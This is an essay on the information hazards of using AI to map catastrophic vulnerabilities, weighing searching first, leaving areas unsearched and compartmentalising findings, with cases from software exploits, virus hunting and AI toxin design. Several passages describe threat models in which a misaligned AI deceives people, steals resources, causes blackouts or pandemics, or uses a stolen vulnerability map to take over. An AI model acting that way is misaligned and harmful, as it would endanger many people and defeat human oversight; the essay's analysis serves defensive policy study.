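# Information hazards of using AI to map catastrophic vulnerabilities

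## What it means to map catastrophic vulnerabilities, and why the map is dangerous

Mapping catastrophic vulnerabilities means systematically searching for and recording weaknesses that would let someone cause great harm with few resources. A weakness here is any feature of software, infrastructure, biology or society that an attacker could exploit. Experts have long done this work by hand. AI systems can now do much of it, as they do for software in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and defenders could in principle use them to search for weaknesses in infrastructure, biology and society too.

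A list of vulnerabilities helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Suppose a building inspector walks round an office block after hours and lists every unlocked door. The list saves the locksmith from trying four hundred handles, but it would save a burglar the same work. Until the locksmith finishes his round, each entry is about equally useful to both. Destroying the list wouldn't lock any doors, though, and a patient burglar could find them without it. Whether the inspector does any good depends on how fast the locksmith works, where the inspector keeps the list, how many burglars there are and how hard they try. The answer is obvious for office blocks, but much less so when the vulnerabilities could be used to kill millions of people and some of them have no fix.

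### Why defenders would go looking

Much of the worry that catastrophic vulnerabilities exist goes back to a thought experiment in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

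Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atom bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make, and partly for that reason only nine states had nuclear weapons when he wrote. Suppose instead that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded many colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, and explaining would have spread the secret. Either way, advances in physics would eventually have allowed any bright student to work out the trick, and a few of those students would have wanted to use it.

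Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the world as it is, and it has three features. States cannot monitor and stop individuals reliably enough to virtually eliminate even the most reviled crimes. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

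Deterrence does little against people like that, and reducing their number helps less than one might hope. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. A new weapon might need hundreds of willing users to devastate civilisation, or just one, and if one is enough, halving a large group still leaves too many. Another option is to work on the weaknesses themselves. The ones that matter here make great damage easy to cause, and the greater the damage, the less easy it has to be. An attack that kills billions counts even if it isn't very easy, while one that destroys a single city counts only if it is easy enough for many people to try.

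Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The case for mapping requires only that some cheap and very destructive attacks exist and that defenders could block some of them in time. But in his alternative history, the period of vulnerability begins when somebody discovers the easy bomb and ends when affordable protection arrives, so a mapping effort that made such a discovery would itself begin that period.

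AI gives people a reason to search for catastrophic vulnerabilities despite the danger. Suppose a company or government builds very capable AI that it has good grounds to trust before anyone builds a hostile one. Its lead will not last, because the cost of training AI to a given level of performance keeps falling and less careful groups will follow. One of them may produce an AI that is hostile or misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. To cause a catastrophe, that AI would need to find only one attack that is cheap, destructive and unguarded, even if the trusted AI were better at other things.

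Several writers think that this could happen even if the trusted AI is very good. Steve Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas) would in many scenarios fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and resources may run short. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that even if every AGI obeys its owner, AGIs will spread to many owners, and whoever attacks first will probably win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that if an attacker can win in one domain, and that is enough for a takeover, strength in every other domain is no help.

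That last claim is close to true by definition, and it does not establish that any such domain exists. The same essay says defenders also have advantages, such as lawful access to money and staff and the cooperation of the authorities, and it leaves the overall balance uncertain. All of this is reasoning from scenarios, but a scenario can be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely. For an unknown number of months or years, defenders have the best AI and face no comparable AI opponent. They could use that time to have their AI look for the attacks a later AI would choose, and fix the vulnerabilities those attacks would exploit.

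### How true information does harm

The standard vocabulary for the danger in this plan also comes from Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He leaves aside the harm that false information can do. The part of his typology that is useful for mapping sorts hazards by what is conveyed.

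A data hazard is a risk from specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Researchers thought they had found one in 2013, when they identified what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, recount that the discoverers published their papers but withheld the sequence. This kept it from poisoners, but also from most of the laboratories that could have worked on an antitoxin or caught the discoverers' mistake. When other laboratories did receive strains of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin.

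An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a capable reader can work them out. Bostrom's example is using fission to make a bomb, and he adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can help others replicate it. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb four years after the end of the war, with the help of information from spies in the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. By the estimate Bostrom cites, it would have succeeded without the spies within another year or two, which suggests that the stolen data only saves time for a state with good physicists.

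An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to information causes harm, even though the information may already be in any library. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague about biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" (quoted in Combating Terrorism Center, 2010). The enemy had repeatedly worried in public that such weapons were simple to make. The programme that followed had a budget of a few thousand dollars, so the attention gave al-Qaeda little more than the idea of pursuing these weapons. States can do more with such an idea. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan took the Western powers' public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own.

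Bostrom argues that because there are countless ways of doing harm, an adversary faces a "vast search task" in working out which would serve him best, and anyone who narrows the field makes that search easier. He concludes that the better defenders focus their thinking on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. A mapping effort focuses that thinking deliberately and at scale. A poor map would be fairly safe if it leaked, but it would also be of little use to anyone.

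Keeping the map secret helps, but less than it seems to. An adversary who learns that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into finding it. The search procedure can leak as well as the results, and Bostrom calls the danger from a process that others can copy a template hazard. He still supports studying risks, though weakly, writing that one likes to believe that studying most risks reduces them on balance. In his later paper, he states more firmly that risk assessment lowers a risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure, and that it can raise the risk by creating information hazards. An organization with no means of acting on the vulnerabilities it finds should therefore probably stop looking for them.

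### What a search leaves behind

A search produces several kinds of finding, and some are more useful to an attacker than others. The simplest is a weakness, which is just the fact that a system fails in some way. Knowing that a door is unlocked is enough for a burglar, but in biology an attacker who knows of a weakness usually still has much work to do. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, guidance for people who find gaps in the tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA, sharply distinguishes discovering a possible gap from making something that could cause harm.

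A method is a worked-out way of exploiting a weakness, and it helps an unskilled attacker far more than knowing about the weakness alone. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to discover is also the most hazardous to reveal, and they note that this piece may be practical know-how rather than an experimental result. Defenders have good reason to want proof that a weakness is real, since false alarms like the botulinum one waste effort. But a mapping AI that proves its point by writing out the complete attack has also supplied the hardest piece. *Five Things Not to Do* advises taking only as many steps towards an actual biological hazard as are needed to show the concern, and leaving any further steps to professionals working under suitable security classification.

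A ranking orders the weaknesses by how much damage they allow or how easy they are to exploit. Defenders can hardly do without one, because they cannot fix everything at once. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* describes how, in 2016, the US Department of Defense and other agencies asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, for a framework to identify and prioritise areas of concern in synthetic biology. A ranking is almost purely an attention hazard, because its value lies in the order and it need not contain any secret facts.

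A record of failed attacks can also help an attacker, though people tend to overlook it. Suppose that there are 1,000 conceivable lines of attack, that ten of them would work, and that an attacker tries them in random order. On average, he finds the first one that works on his 91st attempt (1,001 divided by 11). If he has a list that rules out 900 of the dead ends but identifies no weaknesses, his average drops to about nine. A perfect ranking would bring it down to one, so the list of failures provides most of the possible reduction. These numbers are invented, and real attackers don't choose at random or put the same effort into every attempt. An attack that failed for one searcher may also work for a better one, so a very capable attacker could use the record to find places the defenders have stopped worrying about.

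All four lose value as defenders make repairs. Weaknesses that have been fully fixed are mostly of historical interest. The most dangerous entries on the map are weaknesses that defenders know about but cannot fix.

### Who might use it

The most familiar attackers are people, from a lone extremist to a hostile state, and what they could do with a finding varies greatly. Lewis and colleagues point out that, even with perfect knowledge, only something like a large state can build a nuclear weapon, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. They conclude that if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, defenders can share easily found information fairly widely, because those attackers already have it or soon will. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy insight can be risky, since many of them would never have found it alone,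 and unskilled people gain most from methods.

A thief could also steal the defenders' AI itself by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces, and then run it for himself. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) lists strong security around weights among its measures, so that reckless actors cannot steal and deploy unsafe systems. The stakes are higher for a mapping AI than for most models because the thief can use it to search for the vulnerabilities again, so destroying the map would not help much. If the defenders trained the model on its own findings, he may not even need to repeat the search.

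The later AI that prompted the mapping probably needs the least help, since it could run its own search and devise its own methods given time and computing power. But it may be short of time if it has to act before anyone notices what it is. In that case, a ranking or a record of failures could be more useful to it than any single weakness. How much it would gain depends on whether it would have found the same things anyway, and how soon.

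Disagreement about those quantities leads to three positions on what the defenders should do:

- **Search first.** Defenders should search widely while they alone have AI that can do it well, because the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone lists them; Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes something similar for technology as a whole.
- **Leave some areas unsearched.** Where defenders could not repair what they found, a search mainly helps attackers, and the effort should go into general defences, which protect against a whole class of attacks without anyone knowing the particular one.
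- **Search under compartments.** Defenders should search but split up and restrict the findings, so that each person or AI system holds only what its task needs and no single leak or theft gives away the map.

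## The case for searching first

Those who want to search first have quite different searches in mind. An astronomer wants to map technology as a whole, three authors at an American nuclear weapons laboratory want to look for threats to national security, and Anthropic is already looking for flaws in software.

### Looking into the urn

The astronomer Ćirković objects to how Bostrom's urn works. People draw the balls without knowing their colour, so they can only contain a black one after drawing it, which leads Bostrom towards policing and global governance. Ćirković thinks it makes more sense to look into the urn, find the black balls and leave them there. He imagines a "tech tree", like those in strategy games, that shows which technologies depend on others. Researchers could then check each branch for threats to civilisation.

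Bostrom wrote that deliberately giving up dangerous lines of research, in its general form, "looks exceedingly unpromising". Ćirković answers that repairing his broken-down car would look just as unpromising to someone who knows nothing about cars, since any combination of its tens of thousands of parts might have failed. A sensible owner goes to a mechanic instead of replacing every part or buying a new car. The mechanic knows which groups of parts do what and which ones tend to wear out, without having memorised the manufacturer's documentation. Ćirković thinks technology suits this kind of rough map because engineers build new things in explicit steps from things that already work. They can also work out what known physics allows long before anyone can build it.

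The analogy is flawed because mechanics know which parts fail from seeing many broken cars, whereas nobody has seen an invention destroy a civilisation. A map of black balls would have to come almost entirely from theory, and a good map would be hard to tell from a bad one.

Ćirković himself raises another objection, that the space of possible technologies may be too complex to map. A technology that nobody has predicted probably has weak links to existing knowledge. The worst dangers may also work through culture, as a far more powerful version of deepfakes would, which would make them even harder to model. He replies that confident claims of impossibility have a poor record. Auguste Comte said that we would never learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković admits that this doesn't show that the mapping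 problem is solvable, but he puts the burden of proof on sceptics. That seems too generous, since people who propose a large and possibly dangerous project normally have to show that it has some chance of working. But a partial map could still be useful, as the mechanic's is.

He does not discuss whether someone could misuse the map. He comes closest when he says that "anticipatory ethical analysis", the ethical study of a technology before it exists, should accompany the mapping. But thousands of researchers would have to avoid some line of work to leave a black ball in the urn, and they would want to know why, as Szilard's colleagues did.

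The second half of Ćirković's paper makes the omission stranger, because it considers what sort of person would want to destroy civilisation. Its model is Ye Wenjie, a Chinese astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death. The military later recruits her to a secret radio base because she is brilliant, and she uses its equipment to invite aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism creates people who want the world to end. But Ye Wenjie is also a trusted insider on a secret project, the kind of person a mapping effort would have to worry about.

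### What 100,000 agents might find

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, makes a more practical argument. For decades, American experts could judge what rival states might invent from what they could invent themselves, because everyone relied on the same science and faced the same shortage of talent. AI may make that comparison unreliable by trying approaches that no person has thought of. Past rates of progress are also a poor guide. Between 1994 and 2016, the best accuracy on the most complex proteins in a regular prediction contest rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to match what the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years.

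Generous and colleagues conclude that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer would discover about subjects such as codebreaking. They write that "without trying ourselves it is not possible to know", and that the attempt has to be large.

Generous and colleagues argue for searching at scale by comparing costs. Suppose a government wants a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some widely used codes. It could hire six mathematicians at $20,000 a month each, or $1.44 million a year. The researchers suppose that a very efficient team might produce one promising approach a year. They estimate that AI agents can generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so $1.44 million would pay for 4.8 million AI attempts instead of one human idea. If the human idea has a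 1 in 100 chance of working, the AI search is the better buy as long as each of its attempts has more than a 1 in 480 million chance.

These are rough guesses, and the calculation somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. A thousand algorithms from one model may all be versions of the same bad idea, in which case generating more adds little. The comparison also depends on ideas being easy to check. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, so a searcher can discard millions of failures to find one success. In much of biology, checking takes laboratory work and may itself be dangerous. If each check cost $1,000, the price of one human idea would buy only about 1,440 attempts.

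Where checking takes few resources, attackers can do it too. Generous and colleagues call it a reasonable guess that adversaries are using AI, or soon will be, to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week, though they offer no evidence for that number. They want the American national laboratories to build an "AI Factory for Defense Science" that could do the same. They hope it would give decision makers some warning after powerful AI is created and before it spreads.

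The plan is only partly defensive. The factory would also look for new weapons, and Generous and colleagues favour keeping a wide range of them ready so that the United States could always retaliate. They accept that this could start a destabilising arms race. They also doubt that anyone could modify existing nuclear forces to protect them against the weaknesses AI finds. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, so a warning two years before an attack would be of limited use if the repair required such changes.

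Generous and colleagues do worry about one kind of leak. They compare training AI on the methods defenders use to detect malicious behaviour, as developers currently do, to giving an adversary "our war plans". They don't extend this worry to the list of threats their own factory would produce, though that list would surely be more useful to an adversary.

### The argument from a temporary lead

Anthropic has gone furthest in practice, by giving selected organisations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in their software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme, gave the reason that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely. Anthropic wrote in an update that May that many companies would soon have equally capable models, and that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent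 misuse. In the meantime, the programme gives the most important defenders what Anthropic calls an "asymmetric advantage".

That advantage appeared suddenly. According to Anthropic, its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment. Another developer could presumably make the same jump and might not announce it.

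*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks by AI agents are inevitable. Attackers can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and alter), and attempts cost so little that an attacker can profit even if most of them fail. Zhuo and colleagues therefore want defenders to master AI hacking first, in isolated test environments. They concede that it will be hard to keep these abilities away from real attackers. They describe a thief who has thousands of possible victims and doesn't care which of them he robs. Someone who wants a catastrophe may need one particular attack to work, so a low success rate hinders him more, unless he can keep trying unnoticed.

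Most of these arguments have roughly the same structure:

1. The weaknesses exist already, whether or not defenders look for them.
2. Someone hostile will find them sooner or later.
3. Defenders cannot repair a weakness until they have found it.
4. Whoever first has very capable AI can search better than anyone else, but only for a while.

The conclusion is that defenders should search as widely as they can while their lead lasts.

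The claim that the weaknesses already exist is empirical, and for software it is clearly true. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It is much less certain that there are cheap, unnoticed ways to kill millions of people. Ćirković's black balls are technologies that nobody has invented yet, so they exist only in the sense that physics allows them, and identifying them could be most of the work of inventing them.

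Whether someone hostile will find the same weaknesses is also an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a lot between fields. The OpenBSD flaw supports both sides, since anyone could have found it but apparently nobody reported it for 27 years. Cheap AI search makes such a long wait less likely, but we can't estimate by how much from old discovery rates.

Of the four claims, the claim that finding comes before repair comes closest to being logically necessary, since nobody can write a patch for a flaw they don't know about. But people can protect something without knowing its flaws, just as a guard at the front gate makes an office building safer even if nobody has checked the doors.

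Whether there is a temporary lead is also an empirical question, and the length of that lead depends partly on the leader's own choices. In August 2026, Anthropic added the successor model to its security product and said that the model would soon be in partners' tools as well (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Wider access lets more defenders make repairs while they are still ahead, but it also gives more people a chance to misuse the model or lose control of what it finds.

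Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires a fifth, that defenders can repair enough of what they find before an attacker learns of it. This is an empirical claim too, and I expect most of the disagreement to be about it.

This is also the premise Anthropic has been most frank about, since by May it was finding flaws much faster than anyone could patch them.

The case for searching at once also depends on the length of the defenders' lead, and it is strongest when that lead is moderate. If attackers will catch up in three months, defenders may find many vulnerabilities but repair few of them. If attackers need twenty years, defenders can wait until they have better security and more people to make repairs.

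### When attack is easier than defence

Byrnes's argument that well-behaved AGIs may fail to stop bad ones is a problem for this approach. An out-of-control AGI could steal resources, deceive people, and cause blackouts or pandemics, all without needing agreement from people who want different things. A mapping AI that gets better at searching doesn't necessarily get better at defending. It might find every weakness in a country's power grid and still fix none of them, because the grid has many owners who would each have to find the money and agree to the work.

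Even for software, researchers don't agree on whether AI makes attack easier relative to defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. It found that no single answer was possible because AI would affect the arguments in such different ways.

The best reply to Byrnes is that the advantage can shift from attackers to defenders as searching increases. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows this with a simple model. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, independently and at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is A × (N − D) / N.

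Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect to have nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. At 90 the number falls back to nine, and at 100 it is zero. More searching helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which is much more than twice as good when it covers the whole border as when it covers half. France's fortifications, the Maginot Line, did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940.

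Defenders with a temporary lead could do better than in the equal contest the model assumes, because they could find and repair most of the flaws before the hostile AI existed. They would also need to trust their AI less than Byrnes fears, at least for software, since programmers can test a patch before they install it.

For catastrophic weaknesses, however, the expected number of openings matters less than the chance of having at least one. The table shows that chance under the same model, again with 100 flaws.

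| Flaws defenders find and fix | Chance of an opening if the attacker finds 10 flaws | Chance of an opening if the attacker finds as many as the defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 90 | 67% | almost 100% |
| 99 | 10% | 99% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |

Repairing 99 of 100 flaws rather than 90 helps a lot against an attacker in a hurry, but hardly at all against a later AI that searches as thoroughly as the defenders did, because that AI will very probably find the one flaw they missed. It is less likely to do so if both sides tend to find the same flaws, since a flaw that escaped one very good searcher is probably hard for the next one too. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that such overlap favours the defender, though it offers less protection if the later AI is a better searcher.

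The model also suggests that a small search is a bad idea. Only a thorough search protects much, although it also produces the most dangerous list. Suppose the defenders and the attacker each find ten of the 100 flaws. If the defenders repair theirs, the attacker can expect to lose only one of his ten. If he steals their list before they repair anything, he can expect to have 19. If the defenders instead find 90 flaws, he can expect to have one left after repairs, or 91 if he steals the list first.

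All of this assumes that defenders repair flaws as soon as they find them, and that no new ones appear in the meantime. It also assumes that the number of flaws is limited, which is reasonable for a given version of a program but less so for a society. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the routes to an AI takeover as "somewhat definable and consistent", and mentions exploiting vulnerable systems, manipulating people and quickly acquiring resources. But these are broad categories, and nobody could list every way of manipulating a person, let alone guard against them all.

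In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a different reply to pessimists, arguing that defensive technology will improve as well. Against pandemics, he expects tests that passively detect an infection within hours, monitors that spot unknown viruses in the environment, and better ways of strengthening the immune system. He estimates that combining such methods could cut the number of people each case of an airborne disease infects by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20. A disease that would otherwise spread from each person to eight others would then die out. If he is right, defenders have a good answer to Byrnes. But his argument is a weak one for mapping, because none of these defences requires anyone to find the dangerous virus first.

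## The case for leaving some areas unsearched and building general defences

Defences like Buterin's work without a search for weaknesses, so some people conclude that defenders should deliberately leave certain areas unsearched and spend the money on general defences instead.

Few people would leave every area unsearched. If a programmer can fix a flaw in the week she finds it, looking for flaws is probably worth the risk, although the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned this in 2004. The argument against searching is much stronger for weaknesses that defenders could do nothing about for years after learning of them.

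### Recipes that might never be found

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity. Superintelligent AI might quickly find recipes that people would otherwise have needed centuries to find, or would never have found. This is a reason to doubt the case for searching first, which assumes that someone hostile will find the same weaknesses sooner or later.

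Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) explains how a recipe could stay hidden forever. The number of possible technologies grows so fast that people will never invent most of them. Which ones they do invent depends partly on the ideas and institutions that guide research. A mapping AI could therefore create a danger by finding a recipe that nobody else would have found.

This argument is weakest for the recipes that matter most, those simple enough for a small group to follow. They are probably easier to find than most, and attackers don't pick from all possible technologies at random. No one knows whether such recipes exist, either. Nielsen thinks it likely, but he describes a long exchange with an acquaintance who thinks it extremely unlikely, and admits that neither could prove his case.

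He expects AI to uncover dangerous things because he thinks deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and physicists could not have learned only the useful part. In biology, someone who learns how to reduce a harmful property can often increase it too. Leaving dangerous areas unsearched may therefore mean missing cures. But the purpose of mapping is to find harmful uses, so we should lose fewer cures by giving it up than by giving up the underlying science.

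Developers can also leave an area out of an AI's training data. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, its model of genomes, without any viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants or fungi. Nielsen reports that the model is extremely poor at generating human viruses as a result. But anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further, and its developers warn that this might undo the precaution. Defenders who leave an area unsearched can't easily stop others from searching it.

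How long an area stays unsearched also depends on whether anyone can search it without experiments. Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) points out that even a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power would not reveal how the human body works, because that depends on accidents of evolution that someone has to observe. If biologists refrain from certain experiments, an AI without a laboratory may therefore be unable to fill the gap. The same restraint can't protect codes, because AI can get much further without experiments in fields such as cryptography, where accurate theories already exist.

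Nielsen also describes a paradox in warning about these dangers. The most direct way to convince a sceptic is to describe a workable path to catastrophe, but the more convincing the description, the closer it comes to a set of instructions. Few people will be persuaded by the claim that an AI might discover an easy way to make antimatter bombs. A tested method would persuade everyone, but it would also show them how to make the bombs. An investor once complained to Nielsen that pessimists never explain in convincing detail how things will go wrong, but Nielsen thinks this vagueness is "something to celebrate and preserve".

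He has followed his own advice. When he gave *Which Future?* as a talk in January 2026, it included a section on particular viruses. The section contained only public knowledge, but he cut it from the published version because he saw no good reason to collect the details in one place.

The paradox makes his side's case hard to check, since anyone can claim to know of a danger too terrible to describe. Nielsen adds that explaining a danger convincingly can also avert it, as when scientists described what mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) might do and gave up their own work towards creating them. That probably works best when only a few people could cause the danger and they are reasonable.

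### The dispute over virus hunting

The most detailed real-world debate about whether to search concerns viruses in wild animals. From 2009 to 2020, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran PREDICT, a programme that sampled animals in more than 30 countries to find viruses that could pass to people, before those viruses caused large epidemics. It identified 1,173 viruses, 958 of them new, according to *Virus Field Research* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. USAID planned to spend $125 million over five years on a successor, DEEP VZN, which would collect more than 800,000 samples and determine whether any new viruses in them could infect humans.

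In *Building a global atlas of zoonotic viruses*, Carroll, Watson and colleagues (2018) proposed a Global Virome Project that would spend ten years and $1.2 billion finding most of the viruses that might pass from animals to people. They estimated that mammals and waterfowl carry more than 1.6 million viruses from families that can infect people. Scientists knew of only about 260 viruses in humans. The project would publish its data in an open database and use machine learning to predict which viruses were most likely to emerge. Health workers could then identify an unfamiliar disease sooner and discourage risky contact with animals. Vaccine developers could test candidates against hundreds of related viruses and choose one that worked against many.

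Carroll and colleagues compare the project's cost with the worldwide losses from influenza pandemics, which by one estimate average $570 billion a year. On that figure, the project would pay for itself over ten years if it cut those losses by about one part in 5,000. But an equally small increase in losses, caused by someone using the database to start a pandemic, would cancel the gain. The article discusses fair access to the data but not deliberate misuse.

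Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, was mainly concerned with misuse in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (2021), his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He argued that an attacker needs both to know of a virus that would cause a pandemic and to obtain it. Obtaining one has become much easier, so ignorance is now an important barrier. Of the millions of viruses in nature, probably only a few hundred could cause pandemics, and hardly anyone would try to make one without some confidence that it would spread. Esvelt compared the experiments that provide this confidence to nuclear tests. A ranking backed by such experiments would show attackers which viruses were worth the effort.

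He estimates that thousands of people could make such a virus once scientists had identified it. More than two million people had earned relevant doctorates in the previous 30 years. If one in 20 had the right kind of training, and one in 20 of those were skilled enough, over 5,000 people could make it. Both fractions are guesses. If each were one in 100, the number would fall to about 200, which is still many more than the nine states with nuclear weapons.

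Esvelt then asks his audience to imagine an ideal case, with no laboratory accidents and no more natural pandemics. He asks whether preventing one natural pandemic every 20 years or so would justify giving thousands of people access to dozens of pandemic viruses. He thinks anyone who hesitates over this ideal case should reject the real one. He also estimates that the experiments he wants to stop make up considerably less than 1 per cent of virology, so medicine would probably not lose much.

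The benefits of searching are doubtful too. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in less than two days, so knowing the virus earlier would have saved little design time. Testing takes much longer, and the only way to test whether a vaccine protects people against a virus that has never infected anyone is to deliberately infect volunteers.

*What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?* (Aatresh and Lipsitch, 2025) looked for evidence that finding viruses in animals had led to earlier vaccines. Of the roughly 250 viruses known to infect people, it counted only 11 that scientists had found in animals before the viruses caused clusters of human cases. Three of these, the viruses behind mpox, Rift Valley fever and Zika, went on to cause notable outbreaks. Decades after their discovery, Rift Valley fever and Zika still have no licensed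 human vaccine. The PREDICT virus-discovery programme took more than 500,000 samples and found one new species known to cause disease in people, while its staff were helping to investigate an outbreak that had already begun.

The experts GAO consulted were more favourable. They said that research during the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 had helped scientists develop Covid-19 vaccines quickly, although that research studied a virus already infecting people. In Bangladesh, where bats can contaminate palm sap with the Nipah virus, researchers designed bamboo screens to keep the bats out. But the experts said nobody could show that such research had prevented a pandemic, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

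This poor record is weak evidence about what a full search would achieve. PREDICT found fewer than one in 1,000 of the viruses that Carroll and colleagues think exist, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model a small search gives little protection. Small searches may not do much harm either. Esvelt says that leading scientists had spent well over $100 million looking for pandemic viruses without finding a truly credible threat. If so, they had not yet armed anyone. A better search would increase both the benefit and the danger.

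Esvelt uses the same failure to answer people who say attackers will find the viruses anyway. He argues that if well-funded scientists struggled to find them, a cult or a rogue state probably can't. He thinks powerful states have little use for a weapon that would kill their own citizens, although the Soviet Union prepared smallpox as a weapon. His argument about smaller groups was reasonable in 2021, but it depends on those groups lacking scientific skill, which AI may now give them.

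USAID cancelled DEEP VZN before field work began, as Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reported. In December 2021, the month of Esvelt's testimony, two White House biosecurity officials had privately advised the head of USAID to close it, according to an investigation by The BMJ. *Could our nation's newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, says that White House offices feared foreign actors could use the data to develop biological weapons. Senator Jim Risch instead objected that USAID lacked the controls to keep any viruses it found from causing outbreaks.

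USAID began winding the project down in July 2023, citing "the relative risks and impact of our programming". The project's partners had spent about $7.6 million, Donovan Smith (2023) reported in *Biden administration quashes virus research after critics raise safety concerns*. Tom Kawula, one of the lead researchers, said the project "got tangled up in some politics we couldn't control". Opponents of searching won, but fear of an accident after Covid-19 seems to have helped them at least as much as Esvelt's argument that searching could arm attackers.

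### An exercise with toxic molecules

An AI can produce dangerous findings without any fieldwork. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to look for new drugs. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited it to speak at a conference about how such technology could be misused. The company's researchers had not thought much about the question, so as an experiment they changed a model that normally avoids toxic molecules to generate them instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

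Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described the exercise in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They did not make any of the molecules, and they withheld the new structures and the details that would have made the work easy to repeat. They still felt they had crossed a moral line. They wrote that they could erase the molecules, but "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". Urbina told The Verge that the team had been unsure about publishing. They published because an adversary might already have had the same idea, and they wanted to address the problem early.

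The exercise probably didn't help attackers much. Turning a predicted molecule into a weapon would take much more work, and anyone able to make and deliver a new poison could presumably use an existing one. But the 40,000 molecules didn't help defenders much either, since the researchers had no antidotes to go with them. The useful finding was the general one that a tool for designing medicines could also design poisons. The researchers could have worked that out without running the model, but fewer people would have listened, as Nielsen's paradox suggests.

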